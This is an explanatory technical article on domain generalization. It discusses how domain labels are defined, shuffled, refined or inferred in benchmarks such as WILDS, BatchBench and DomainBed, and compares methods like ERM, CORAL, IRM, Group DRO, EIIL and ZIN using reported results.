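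$$\operatorname{Cov}(c_1, c_2) = \operatorname{Var}(p_u) = \sigma_B^2.$$

With two reviews from each of 10,000 people, this test would estimate a standard deviation of 13 points to within about one point. It could show whether the model's performance varies as much among occasional reviewers as among prolific ones, but it could not identify the individuals for whom the model performs poorly.

### The same reviews by year and by product

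The size of the shift in Amazon reviews depends on which field defines the domains. Koh and colleagues also split the reviews by year, training on a million reviews from 2000 to 2013 and testing on reviews from 2014 to 2018. Average accuracy was 76.0% on the later years, slightly higher than on the training years. A model trained on the later years scored at most 1.1 points higher on them.

Splitting by product category gave mixed results. A model trained on four categories (books, films and television, home and kitchen, and electronics) had 75.4% accuracy on new reviews in those categories. On 23 unseen categories, its accuracy ranged from 69.4% for luxury beauty products to 91.2% for gift cards, and 18 of the 23 were easier than the training categories.

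The shift caused the largest loss on clothing, shoes and jewelry, where accuracy was 75.2%, nearly eight points below the 83.0% reached by a model trained on reviews from that category. Comparing accuracy across categories would miss this loss, because accuracy on the training categories was almost the same. The loss was two points for pet supplies and smaller or absent for most other categories. Some of the category-specific models had far fewer training reviews, which could hide further losses.

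The number of training domains also mattered. Koh and colleagues compared the four-category model with one trained on the same number of reviews, all of them about books. The four-category model was more accurate in 20 of the 23 unseen categories, usually by one or two percentage points.

On Yelp, the largest loss by year was 3.1 points, and the 10th-percentile score was 56.0% for both familiar and new reviewers. When each reviewer has 25 reviews, that score changes in steps of four points, so a small difference might not show.

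Some of the contrast between fields comes from how Koh and colleagues scored them. They used average accuracy for years and categories but 10th-percentile accuracy for reviewers. Average accuracy on Amazon falls by 2.8 points for new reviewers, slightly less than the largest drop by year on Yelp, which they called modest. Amazon-WILDS meets the requirement of a large drop because it is scored on accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

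### Keeping only the shifts that hurt

WILDS includes only shifts with large drops in performance, so it leaves out the splits by year and by product, as well as a collection of driving videos. In the videos, the accuracy of a model that detected which kinds of objects appear in an image fell only from 87.9% in New York to 86.9% in California. The model did better on images taken outside daytime than on a mixture of day and night.

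Another rejected dataset showed large differences that were not due to a shift. It records pedestrians stopped by New York police, and the model had to predict who carried a weapon. Accuracy differed widely by race and location, but training specifically on the worst-served groups did not help. Koh and colleagues think the records may be noisier for those groups, possibly because of biased policing. (They oppose the policy and any automated version of it.)

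They require a large drop because they built WILDS to develop better training methods, and a method cannot close a gap that does not exist. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, support this with results for 22 methods. Where ERM was about equally accurate on every group, the methods' scores were also close together, which makes it hard to tell good methods from poor ones. On one such dataset of photographs, the standard deviation was 0.65 points for ERM's accuracy across groups and 2.2 points for worst-group accuracy across methods. On CelebA, the two figures were 23.6 and 13.9.

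But WILDS tests methods only on harmful shifts, which limits what it can show about their use in practice. A hospital or shop considering Group DRO does not know in advance whether it faces a harmful shift. On Amazon reviews, Group DRO lowered average accuracy by about two points. If the shift itself lowers accuracy by only one point, as it did across years, such a method would do more harm than the shift.

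The selection can also mislead readers about which fields matter. Someone who read only about the ten WILDS datasets would learn that reviewers are a difficult kind of domain, but not that the year of a review hardly matters. Koh and colleagues published the weaker results in an appendix, but a tally of those results would not give the share of real shifts that harm performance, because nobody drew the datasets at random from the places where people use models.

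### Identities mentioned in comments

CivilComments contains 448,000 comments on news articles, and a classifier has to decide whether each is toxic. At least ten crowdworkers judged the toxicity of each comment, and the majority vote set the label. Crowdworkers also marked which identities a comment mentions. Koh and colleagues use eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

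Earlier classifiers had learned to treat mentions of certain identities as a sign of toxicity. To detect this, Koh and colleagues divide the comments on each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic ones, and score the model by its lowest accuracy on any of the 16 groups. If they divided comments only by identity, a model could flag too many harmless comments about one identity, miss too many toxic ones about another, and still have equal accuracy on both. The groups overlap because a comment may mention several identities, and they exclude the many comments that mention none.

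The labels record which identities a comment mentions, and the dataset has no information about who wrote it. A classifier could therefore do well on all 16 groups and still misjudge harmless comments in African American English that mention no identity. The dataset cannot be used to measure such errors.

Koh and colleagues merged some identities so that each group would have enough comments. "LGBTQ" combines gay or lesbian, bisexual, transgender, other sexual orientations and other genders, and "other religions" combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and remaining religious identities. They left out psychiatric or mental illness because it had too few comments. They also tripled the size of the original test set, and every group has at least 500 test comments.

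Merging groups reduces noise but can hide failures, as a single score for Africa can in FMoW. ERM was right on 57.4% of the 520 toxic comments that mention other religions, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. A group a fifth that size would have a standard error of nearly five points. But comments that attack Jews may well use different language from comments that attack atheists, and the merged group has only one score for both.

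### Two groups or 512

The 2021 baselines on CivilComments differ in how they group the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over five seeds.

| Method | Training groups | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 92.2 (0.1) | 56.0 (3.6) |
| Reweighted | toxic or not | 89.8 (0.4) | 69.2 (0.9) |
| Group DRO | toxic or not | 90.2 (0.3) | 69.1 (1.8) |
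| Reweighted | toxic or not × mentions Black or not | 89.2 (0.6) | 66.2 (1.2) |
| CORAL | same four groups | 88.7 (0.5) | 65.6 (1.3) |
| IRM | same four groups | 88.8 (0.7) | 66.3 (2.1) |
| Group DRO | same four groups | 89.9 (0.5) | 70.0 (2.0) |

CivilComments is the only WILDS dataset where a method with domain labels clearly won in Koh and colleagues' main comparison, with Group DRO scoring 70.0% and ERM 56.0%. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight raises the score to 69.2% without any demographic information, and the remaining 0.8 points are less than one standard error. ERM's main weakness was that it classified too many toxic comments as non-toxic, because toxic comments are rare.

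Group DRO beat reweighting by 3.8 points when both used the same four groups, a difference of more than three standard errors. Adaptive weights may therefore help when fixed weights on small groups hurt performance, but they were not needed to reach 69%.

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* uses class-balanced training as its ordinary baseline, which reaches a worst-group accuracy of 66.6%. Training on another 1.5 million labeled comments of the same kind raised it only to 69.4%. Bell and colleagues compared 22 methods and found that Group DRO was the best on CivilComments, at 72.5%.

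Koh and colleagues chose the Black identity for the four-group version because non-toxic comments that mention it had the lowest accuracy of all non-toxic groups, 72.2%, under Group DRO with two groups. Adding the identity raised accuracy somewhat on comments that mention it but lowered accuracy on others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. They also ran Group DRO with 512 groups, one for each combination of toxicity and the eight identities, and performance was similar.

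In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) likewise found that finer groups made little difference on a modified version of CivilComments. Dividing mentions of gender into male and other, or grouping comments by mentions of Christianity rather than religion in general, did not significantly change the results of Group DRO or of resampling, which draws equally from every group.

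Whether the groups captured the cause of the errors mattered far more. In the training data, mentions of gender were linked to toxicity, and the link was stronger in one of the two groups defined by mentions of religion. The test data had no such link. On validation data that resembled the training set, ERM's accuracy differed by 9.5 points between the religion groups but only 1.6 points between the gender groups. Someone looking for a disparity to correct would therefore have chosen religion, even though the errors came from the link between gender and toxicity.

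Alloula and colleagues built three image datasets with the same structure. For each dataset, they measured accuracy on the worse of the two groups that showed the disparity, which in CivilComments were the religion groups. Averaged over all four datasets, this accuracy was 70.5% with ERM. It fell to 69.4% when training used those groups and rose to 77.9% when training used groups based on the actual cause and the label. Alloula and colleagues knew the cause because they had created it, but researchers seldom know the cause in real data.

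Even a large gap between groups need not come from the model. Annotators may disagree more often about comments on some identities, which would lower any classifier's accuracy on those comments. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, recommend stating assumptions about what causes such differences and how the data was selected before drawing conclusions from them. For CivilComments, the individual crowdworkers' votes could show whether people also disagree most about the comments that the model gets wrong.

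## Experiments that shuffle, refine or infer the domain labels

If training methods need the information in domain labels, changing the labels should change the results. When two researchers reassigned medical images to centers at random, two methods lost between 0.7 and 2.9 points, so the real labels helped. Making labels finer or coarser can also change the results, and the best level of detail depends on the method and the dataset. Other researchers discard the labels and let an algorithm infer new ones, which has sometimes worked as well as the given labels. But that success depends on an assumption about which features are unreliable, which nobody can check from pooled data alone.

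### Shuffled medical centers

Hong and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation*, randomly reassigned the medical center labels of the training images, keeping the number of images per center the same. They then retrained two methods that use these labels, Dofe and CDDSA. The two tasks were outlining the optic disc and its central cup in retinal photographs from four centers, and outlining the prostate in MRI scans from five centers. Each center was held out in turn for testing.

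The table gives Dice scores, in percent, which measure how well the predicted outline overlaps with the true one. It also includes scores for a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, trained on the pooled images without center labels.

| Method | Retina, true labels | Retina, shuffled | Prostate, true labels | Prostate, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dofe | 83.91 | 83.26 | 84.79 | 83.00 |
| CDDSA | 82.84 | 80.80 | 83.50 | 80.59 |
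| U-Net, no labels | 80.81 | – | 82.92 | – |

Hong and Liu trained each model only once, and the prostate test sets contain three to six patients per center, so the individual scores are unreliable. But the scores fell fairly consistently after shuffling. Of the 16 retina scores (two methods, four centers, disc and cup), 13 fell, as did all ten prostate scores, though one of those fell by only 0.01.

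On the retina images, Dofe led the U-Net by 3.10 points with true labels and by 2.45 with random ones, so most of its advantage came from other parts of the method. On the prostate scans, it lost nearly all of its 1.87-point lead when the labels were random. CDDSA with random labels only matched the U-Net on the retina images and was 2.3 points worse on the prostate scans.

Wrong labels can therefore be worse than none, and the reason may be how CDDSA uses them. It computes a short "style code" for the appearance of each image, and trains the network to make these codes similar for images from the same center and different for images from different centers. With random labels, this trains the network to separate images that look alike. The drop in score therefore reflects both the loss of useful information and the harm from false information.

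Shuffling the domain labels would be a cleaner test for CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. It makes every domain a random sample from the same pooled distribution, $P_1 = \dots = P_K = P$. Apart from sampling noise, the domains then have equal feature covariances, the same optimal classifier and the same loss, so all three methods nearly reduce to ERM. The difference between their scores with true and shuffled labels would measure how much the labels contribute.

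Hong and Liu ran the experiment to promote their own method, UniDDG, which ignores centers and treats every image as its own domain. They argue that center labels are unreliable because images from one center differ about as much as images from different centers. But shuffling the labels made more difference than it should have if they were close to arbitrary, so the labels seem to be imperfect but informative.

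UniDDG scored higher than both methods with true labels, at 84.43 on the retina images and 86.96 on the prostate scans. A version that grouped styles by center scored 83.61 and 86.02. That version also had an extra loss term and different consistency constraints, and Hong and Liu acknowledge that the difference cannot be attributed to the grouping alone.

### Four cell types under one batch label

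In RxRx1, the WILDS dataset of microscope images of human cells, a classifier has to recognize which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received, counting no treatment as one of the classes. The company Recursion ran the same experiment 51 times, and each run, called a batch, is a domain. Each batch contains only one of four cell types. HUVEC cells fill 24 batches, two other types fill 11 each, and U2OS cells fill five. The batch labels alone don't show which batches share a cell type.

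In the 2021 baselines, ERM classified 29.9% of images from new batches correctly, CORAL 28.4%, Group DRO 23.0% and IRM 8.2%. Label shift, a possible cause in iWildCam, cannot explain these results, because by design almost every batch contains every treatment in the same proportions. The hidden cell types might explain them. The 33 training batches form 528 pairs, of which only 165, or 31%, share a cell type. In the other 69%, CORAL penalizes differences between cell types as well as between batches. If a treatment looks different in each cell type, the network may need the differences that CORAL penalizes. A version of CORAL that compared batches only within a cell type would test this explanation.

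Group DRO has a related problem. It treats a batch with a high loss the same way whether the loss is high because the cell type is rare or because something went wrong in the laboratory.

The mix of cell types also affects the scores. ERM had 29.9% accuracy on the test batches but 19.4% on the validation batches. Half of the 14 test batches contain HUVEC, the most common type in training, while each of the four validation batches contains a different type.

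Even if batch labels were perfect, some differences between batches would not be safe to remove. For example, a richer growth medium can make cells multiply, and so can a treatment that activates growth genes. A method that removes the effect of the medium may also remove some of the effect of the treatment.

The baselines are far below the best possible result. In a 2019 competition on fuller images from the same experiments, the top entrants identified treatments in the test batches almost perfectly. They used larger networks and information from below the batch level, including the known treatments in control wells and the fact that each treatment normally appears once per batch.

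### Source, batch or plate

*BatchBench* (Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer, 2026) contains cell images from 13 laboratories, called sources, and the task is to identify which of 2,000 chemical compounds the cells received. Four sources form a private test set. Every image is labelled with its source, its batch within that source, and its plate within that batch. Researchers choose which level to use, and the paper lists the best level for adapting a model as an open question.

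A finer label gives purer domains but fewer examples in each. Suppose a method needs the average value of some feature on the plate it is about to classify. Let single images on a plate vary with variance $\sigma^2$, and let plate averages vary around the source average with variance $\tau^2$. Estimating the plate's average from its own $n_p$ images gives an error variance of $\sigma^2/n_p$. Using all $n_s$ images from the source instead gives roughly $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_s$. The plate is the better domain when

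$$\tau^2 > \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_p} - \frac{1}{n_s}\right).$$

The public part of BatchBench has 95,215 images from nine sources, 102 batches and 1,534 plates, or about 10,600 images per source, 930 per batch and 62 per plate. Plates are therefore the better choice once $\tau^2$ exceeds 1.6% of $\sigma^2$, a low threshold.

Estimating a covariance matrix takes more data than estimating an average. The baselines use ResNet-18, which produces 512 features, but a covariance matrix estimated from 62 images can capture variation in at most 61 directions. CORAL could therefore need coarser domain labels than a method that only adjusts averages, even on the same data.

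The published baselines do not show which level is best, because the method changes along with the level. CORAL and DANN, which both try to remove domain differences from the features, use sources as domains during training. AdaBN leaves training unchanged and, at test time, replaces the feature means and variances stored in the network with those of the plate. ARM-BN does the same at test time, but it also trains the network to work with such statistics.

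| Method | Domain used | All test images | Eight control compounds | 293 reference compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 17.5 | 46.5 | 1.2 |
| DANN | source | 17.0 | 46.5 | 0.3 |
| CORAL | source | 20.1 | 50.2 | 3.4 |
| AdaBN | plate | 24.4 | 64.6 | 1.9 |
| ARM-BN | plate at test time | 26.0 | 66.5 | 3.5 |

(The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over three seeds.)

Topf and colleagues conclude that removing domain differences in training does not improve on ERM, citing DANN. But CORAL beat ERM by 2.6 points, nearly three standard errors, although three seeds are few for such a comparison. AdaBN's larger gain came almost entirely from the eight control compounds, which appear on every plate and have thousands of training images each. On the reference compounds, CORAL did better than AdaBN.

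Plates also differ in the compounds they carry. The 293 reference compounds occur on only 76 of the 1,534 public plates. Adapting to a plate's average image therefore means adapting partly to its compounds, which could remove some of the signal along with the laboratory effects.

### Domains from a tree of diagnoses

Hospital records allow an even wider choice of levels. A researcher can treat each patient as a domain, or treat all of a hospital's patients as one domain. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the level vary between parts of the data. Its method, UdonCare, starts from ICD-9, a standard classification of diseases that branches from broad chapters to specific codes.

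The algorithm scores every node of this tree. A node scores higher if the diagnoses below it have similar learned features, and the score also balances how many diagnoses the node covers against how specific it is. Working from the bottom up, the algorithm either merges diagnoses under their parent or keeps them apart. Each remaining node defines a domain, and a patient with several diseases can belong to several domains. UdonCare then subtracts the part of each patient's features that points in the same direction as the features of those domains. It recomputes the domains three times during training.

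In one dataset, UdonCare merged the 15 heart failure codes at a middle level of the tree and grouped essential hypertension under a broader node. It kept several forms of acute rheumatic fever separate because their features were widely scattered. Cutting the whole tree at one level could not produce all three results.

Hu and colleagues compared UdonCare with four such fixed levels at predicting patients' next diagnoses. UdonCare did better than all four. Among the fixed levels, the two middle ones did better than the broad chapters or the single codes, but neither was best on both datasets. This fits the trade-off between purity and sample size, since broad chapters mix unlike patients and single codes leave few patients in each group.

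However, UdonCare's strongest competitor was often ManyDG, an older method with very fine domains, since it treats each patient as a domain. In one test, Hu and colleagues trained on patients with public insurance and predicted deaths among patients with private insurance. They measured AUPRC, a score for rare outcomes that is higher when a model ranks the patients who die above the others. Ordinary training scored 11.1, ManyDG 14.1 and UdonCare 15.9, while a model trained on privately insured patients scored 17.0. ManyDG and UdonCare also differ in how they use their domains, so these scores do not isolate the effect of how fine the domains are. Hu and colleagues were also promoting UdonCare as their own method.

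This test split the data by insurance but defined the domains by diagnosis. A useful training label may therefore differ from the field that defines the test.

### Inferring labels from a model's mistakes

Some methods need no recorded domain labels. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces EIIL, a method that infers domains, which it calls environments. EIIL first trains a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually by ERM, and freezes it. It then searches for the division of the training data that makes this model look as unstable as possible. Finally, it discards the reference model and trains a new one with IRM or Group DRO, using the inferred domains as labels.

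The search turns IRM around. IRM keeps the domains fixed and changes the model to reduce the penalty, while EIIL keeps the model fixed and changes the domains to increase it. Let $q_i(e)$ be the probability that example $i$ belongs to domain $e$. The algorithm adjusts these probabilities to maximize

$$\big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, \tilde R^e(w \cdot \tilde\Phi, q)\big\rVert, \qquad \tilde R^e(\tilde\Phi, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(\tilde\Phi(x_i), y_i).$$

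The gradient is the same one as in IRM's penalty.

Colored MNIST is a standard test for IRM. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but 25% of the labels are flipped, so a digit's shape agrees with its label only 75% of the time. The digits are also colored, and the color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. ERM relies on color because it predicts the label better than shape does in the training data.

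If the reference model uses only color, the most revealing division puts all the digits whose color agrees with the label in one domain and the rest in the other. A color rule is then always right in the first domain and never right in the second, whereas in the given domains it is right 80% and 90% of the time. Inferred domains can therefore expose an unreliable clue more clearly than the given ones.

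| Dataset and score | ERM | Inferred labels | Given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

The last two columns use IRM on Colored MNIST and Group DRO on the other datasets. Waterbirds shows cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds, and its hardest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 training images. Without any background labels, EIIL grouped most of the birds that appear on unusual backgrounds into the same inferred domain.

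The 2.9-point lead over the given labels on Colored MNIST is only slightly larger than the standard deviations of the two scores, 2.3 and 2.7. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) also reports that inferred domains can do better than the hand-made ones on this dataset, and uses EIIL to apply invariant learning to data from a single domain. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the true groups still did better than the inferred ones. The CivilComments gain needs caution as well, because weighting toxic and non-toxic comments equally had already produced a large gain. Creager and colleagues also tuned the CivilComments settings using worst-group validation accuracy, so the full procedure still needed some group labels.

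EIIL works only if its reference model relies on the spurious feature, which in Colored MNIST is color. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the share of flipped labels. With more than 20% flipped, EIIL matched or exceeded IRM with the given domain labels. With 10% to 20% flipped, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. With less than 10% flipped, ERM did well and EIIL failed. Shape then predicted the label better than color did, so the reference model learned shape, and the inferred domains made shape look unreliable.

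Stopping the reference model's training early helped on Waterbirds, probably because networks learn simple features such as background color first. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) instead alternates between updating the domains and updating the new model, so that better knowledge of the stable features can improve the domains. Creager and colleagues had tried alternating updates and found no benefit. With or without alternation, the method still needs some basis for deciding which feature is unreliable.

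### Two explanations for the same pooled data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that pooled inputs and labels do not contain this information. The digits can illustrate its counterexample, which compares two possible cases. Both cases have two domains of equal size. In the first, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both domains, while color agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, so shape is the stable clue. In the second, color agrees 85% of the time in both domains, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, so color is the stable clue.

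Pooling the domains gives average agreement rates of 75% for shape and 85% for color in both worlds. Given the label, the two clues are independent in each domain, so the pooled shares are also identical:

| Which clue agrees with the label | Share of pooled data |
|---|---|
| both | $0.75 \times 0.85 = 63.75\%$ |
| only shape | $0.75 \times 0.15 = 11.25\%$ |
| only color | $0.25 \times 0.85 = 21.25\%$ |
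| neither | $0.25 \times 0.15 = 3.75\%$ |

An algorithm that receives only the pooled data, however much of it, must treat the two worlds alike, so it will rely on an unstable clue in at least one of them. With the domain labels, anyone can calculate the agreement rates in each domain and see which rate changes.

Lin and colleagues also prove a general version. For any pooled distribution that comes from stable and unstable features in this way, another process can produce exactly the same distribution while making some of the unstable features stable. They tested the consequence by building the second world from colored digits:

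| Method | Domain labels | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when color is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL fails in the second world because it still assumes that the clue ERM prefers is the unstable one. The theorem does not make label-free methods useless, since this assumption may be reasonable for the background of a photograph. But it has to come from knowledge of the problem. (A search for failing patient groups has a way out when a doctor can look at a group and recognize the cause.)

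The example also shows that domain labels are useful when the domains differ in how often color agrees with the class label. If color agreed with the class label 85% of the time in both domains of the first world, the domain labels would not reveal that color was unstable. Likewise, hospital labels do not reveal that chest drains are an unstable clue when doctors at every hospital use them equally often.

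### Metadata that can stand in for domains

Lin and colleagues suggest keeping the metadata but using an algorithm to divide it into domains. Their method, ZIN, takes a field $Z$, such as a date or a location, and learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns each example to one of a few domains (two by default). It looks for the division in which separate classifiers for each domain most outperform a shared one, while training the features to reduce that difference. Because the division can depend only on $Z$, the algorithm cannot group examples simply by whether a model got them right.

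The choice of field has to meet two conditions. Write $X_v$ for the stable features, $X_s^k$ for each unstable feature, and $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once something is known. The conditions are

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho.$$

The first condition means that the metadata adds nothing about the label once the stable features are known. The second means that, for every unstable feature, there is some division of the metadata across which its link to the label varies. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, ZIN finds the stable features if both conditions hold. It can drop a stable feature if the first fails and keep an unstable one if the second fails.

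The experiments with ZIN fit these conditions. One experiment trained models to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested them in Africa. ERM had 58.3% accuracy on the test data. ZIN reached 66.1% with latitude and longitude as metadata, but only 62.5% with climate measurements. Climate helps to predict whether a place is grassland even when the other features are known, so it violates the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% without metadata, so its assumption seems to have worked reasonably well here.

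A learned division can also do better than fixed intervals. Lin and colleagues predicted the prices of houses built after 1950 from houses built between 1900 and 1950. They adjusted prices for the year of construction. ZIN, which used that year to learn its division, had a mean squared error of 0.48 on the worst test group. IRM with five fixed ten-year domains had 0.68, about the same as ERM's 0.67. The year was useful, but the ten-year intervals may have been poor domains.

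The second condition is easier to meet with more metadata. Lin and colleagues trained models to recognize smiles in CelebA images selected so that smiling was misleadingly correlated with gender. They withheld the gender label and gave ZIN other attributes, such as age and eyeglasses. ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one attribute, the same as ERM's, but rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with the gender label.

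Label shift can easily make hospital and camera labels violate the first condition. Knowing the place then helps identify what an unclear picture shows, so a strict search for invariance could reject features of the disease or the animal itself.

Finding the stable features would not guarantee the best predictions either. In the first world of colored digits, shape gives 75% accuracy in every domain, while color gives 90% in one domain but only 10% in the test data. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* that when the unstable features carry extra information, a model that uses only stable features has a higher minimum loss in every domain than a model that uses both kinds in the best way for that domain. They also found that training on stable features alone did not beat training on the original medical images with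 heavy data augmentation.

### When the domain should change the prediction

So far, the labels have served only to train the model. Zhu and colleagues ask when metadata can also reduce errors at the moment of prediction. Let $M$ be the metadata of a domain. The best rules without and with it are

$$f_{\text{pool}}(x) = \arg\max_k P(Y=k \mid x), \qquad f_{\text{info}}(x,m) = \arg\max_k P(Y=k \mid x, m).$$

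Let $R_{\text{pool}}$ and $R_{\text{info}}$ be their error rates, and let $\gamma(x,m)$ be the difference between the probabilities of the two likeliest labels when $m$ is known. Zhu and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}} \ne f_{\text{info}}\}\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{pool}} - R_{\text{info}} \;\le\; P(f_{\text{pool}} \ne f_{\text{info}}).$$

The metadata lowers the error only where it changes the best prediction, and it helps more where the new prediction is more certain.

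In a simple example, two equally common groups of readers label the same sentence. Members of the first group call it positive with probability 0.9, and members of the second with probability 0.2. Without the group, the probability is 0.55, so the best guess is "positive" for everyone, with an error rate of 45%. With the group, the best guess for the second group becomes "negative", and the error rates are 10% and 20%, or 15% on average, a gain of 30 points. The lower bound is also 30 points, because the prediction changes for half of the readers, and for them the probabilities of the two labels differ by $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$.

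Now let the second group call the sentence positive with probability 0.6. The groups still disagree a good deal, but "positive" is the best guess for both. The error rate is 25% with or without the group, so a classifier that ignores the group loses nothing in accuracy. (Its estimated probability of 0.75 would still be wrong for both groups.)

Zhu and colleagues call the first kind of case posterior drift, meaning that the best prediction for the same input varies with the domain. If the difference in probability is always at least $\gamma$, and two random metadata values for the same input lead to different best predictions with probability at least $\epsilon$, then knowing the metadata lowers the error rate by at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. In the first example, this guarantees a gain of 15 points, half of the actual gain. Posterior drift also occurs when a blurred picture is probably an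 ocelot at one camera and probably a fox at another.

When one rule is best in every domain, $R_{\text{pool}} = R_{\text{info}}$. This only partly explains why ERM is hard to beat on many image benchmarks, because the result compares the best possible rules, as if the data were unlimited. With a few training hospitals, ERM may not find the rule that works everywhere, and domain labels could still help a training method find it.

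The largest gain in the experiments came from annotators' demographic profiles, which raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. The 1,481 training annotators often disagreed about the same sentence, so posterior drift was strong. IRM and CORAL, which used the annotator labels only in training, did no better than ERM. A 41-point gain is surprisingly large for demographic facts alone. If some of the 878 test annotators had also labeled training sentences, the gain could partly come from detailed profiles that identify individual annotators.

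The metadata alone was not enough, though. D3G, an older method that also uses profiles at test time, reached only 54.2%. It trains a separate output layer for each domain and uses the metadata to weight the layers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this works poorly with many domains and little labeled data for each, whereas their model learns from all the annotators together.

They also tested a case with little or no posterior drift, recognizing seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Adding a description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch", raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points for three small image models and by 0 to 0.8 points for their larger versions. Zhu and colleagues had predicted this pattern. A limited model may be unable to represent the one rule that suits every style, so the description makes its task easier, while a more flexible model needs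 it less.

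## Re-evaluations that change the ranking of methods

A training method's rank depends on how researchers evaluate it as well as on the labels it uses. Several studies have kept the methods the same and changed the tuning, the data used to choose the final model, or the number of test domains. When two researchers gave every method the same tuning in 2020, none beat ERM by more than a point on average. In the WILDS comparison a year later, a method clearly beat ERM on only one of ten datasets. Some methods do differ from ERM when tested on several domains at once, but their order also changes with the pretraining. Even a stable ranking can be misleading, because a model that does better on a whole test set may do worse on a large part of it.

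### Equal tuning in DomainBed

By 2020, dozens of papers had proposed methods for domain generalization, each tested with its own networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, software that runs all the methods under the same conditions. It started with nine methods, among them ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, and seven image datasets. Only Terra Incognita, whose domains are four camera locations, has domains like those of WILDS. In the others, the domain is a style of picture, the collection a photograph came from, or an artificial change such as rotating a digit.

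Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain, then repeated the study twice with new settings, seeds and splits. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

They argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings, since nobody has labeled data from the domain where the model will be used. They compared three ways of choosing:

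- Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of each training domain and picks the model that does best on these images. This is ID validation.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains a model without one of the training domains, tests it on that domain, and repeats this for each of them. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all the training domains.
- Test-domain validation picks the model that does best on images from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, but it indicates how much a better choice could gain.

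The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, in percent.

| Method | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

None of the other eight methods beat ERM by more than one point, however the model was chosen. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. Some gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparing new methods with a weak version of ERM, as also happened on FMoW. The later, published version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* covers fourteen methods.

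The averages depend heavily on single datasets. IRM ranks eighth of the nine methods with training-domain validation but second with test-domain validation. The change comes almost entirely from Colored MNIST, the artificial set of colored digits, where its accuracy rises from 51.8% to 70.2%. On the other six datasets, IRM with test-domain validation has the lowest average, about 69%, compared with 70.7% for ERM. More than two thirds of Group DRO's deficit in the first column comes from DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%.

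On Terra Incognita, the camera dataset, the choice of validation data affected scores more than the choice of method. With validation data from the training domains, the nine methods scored between 46.1% and 49.3%. Validating on data from the test camera instead raised ERM's score from 47.2% to 52.7%.

### Ten datasets in WILDS

Koh and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2021 on the WILDS datasets, whose domains mostly come from metadata. The table gives ERM's main score on each dataset and how far the other methods scored above or below it.

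| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | +1.8 | −15.9 | −7.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | −10.8 | −6.1 | −1.9 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | −1.5 | −21.7 | −6.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | −9.3 | −11.6 | −4.8 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | −3.3 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | +9.6 | +10.3 | +14.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
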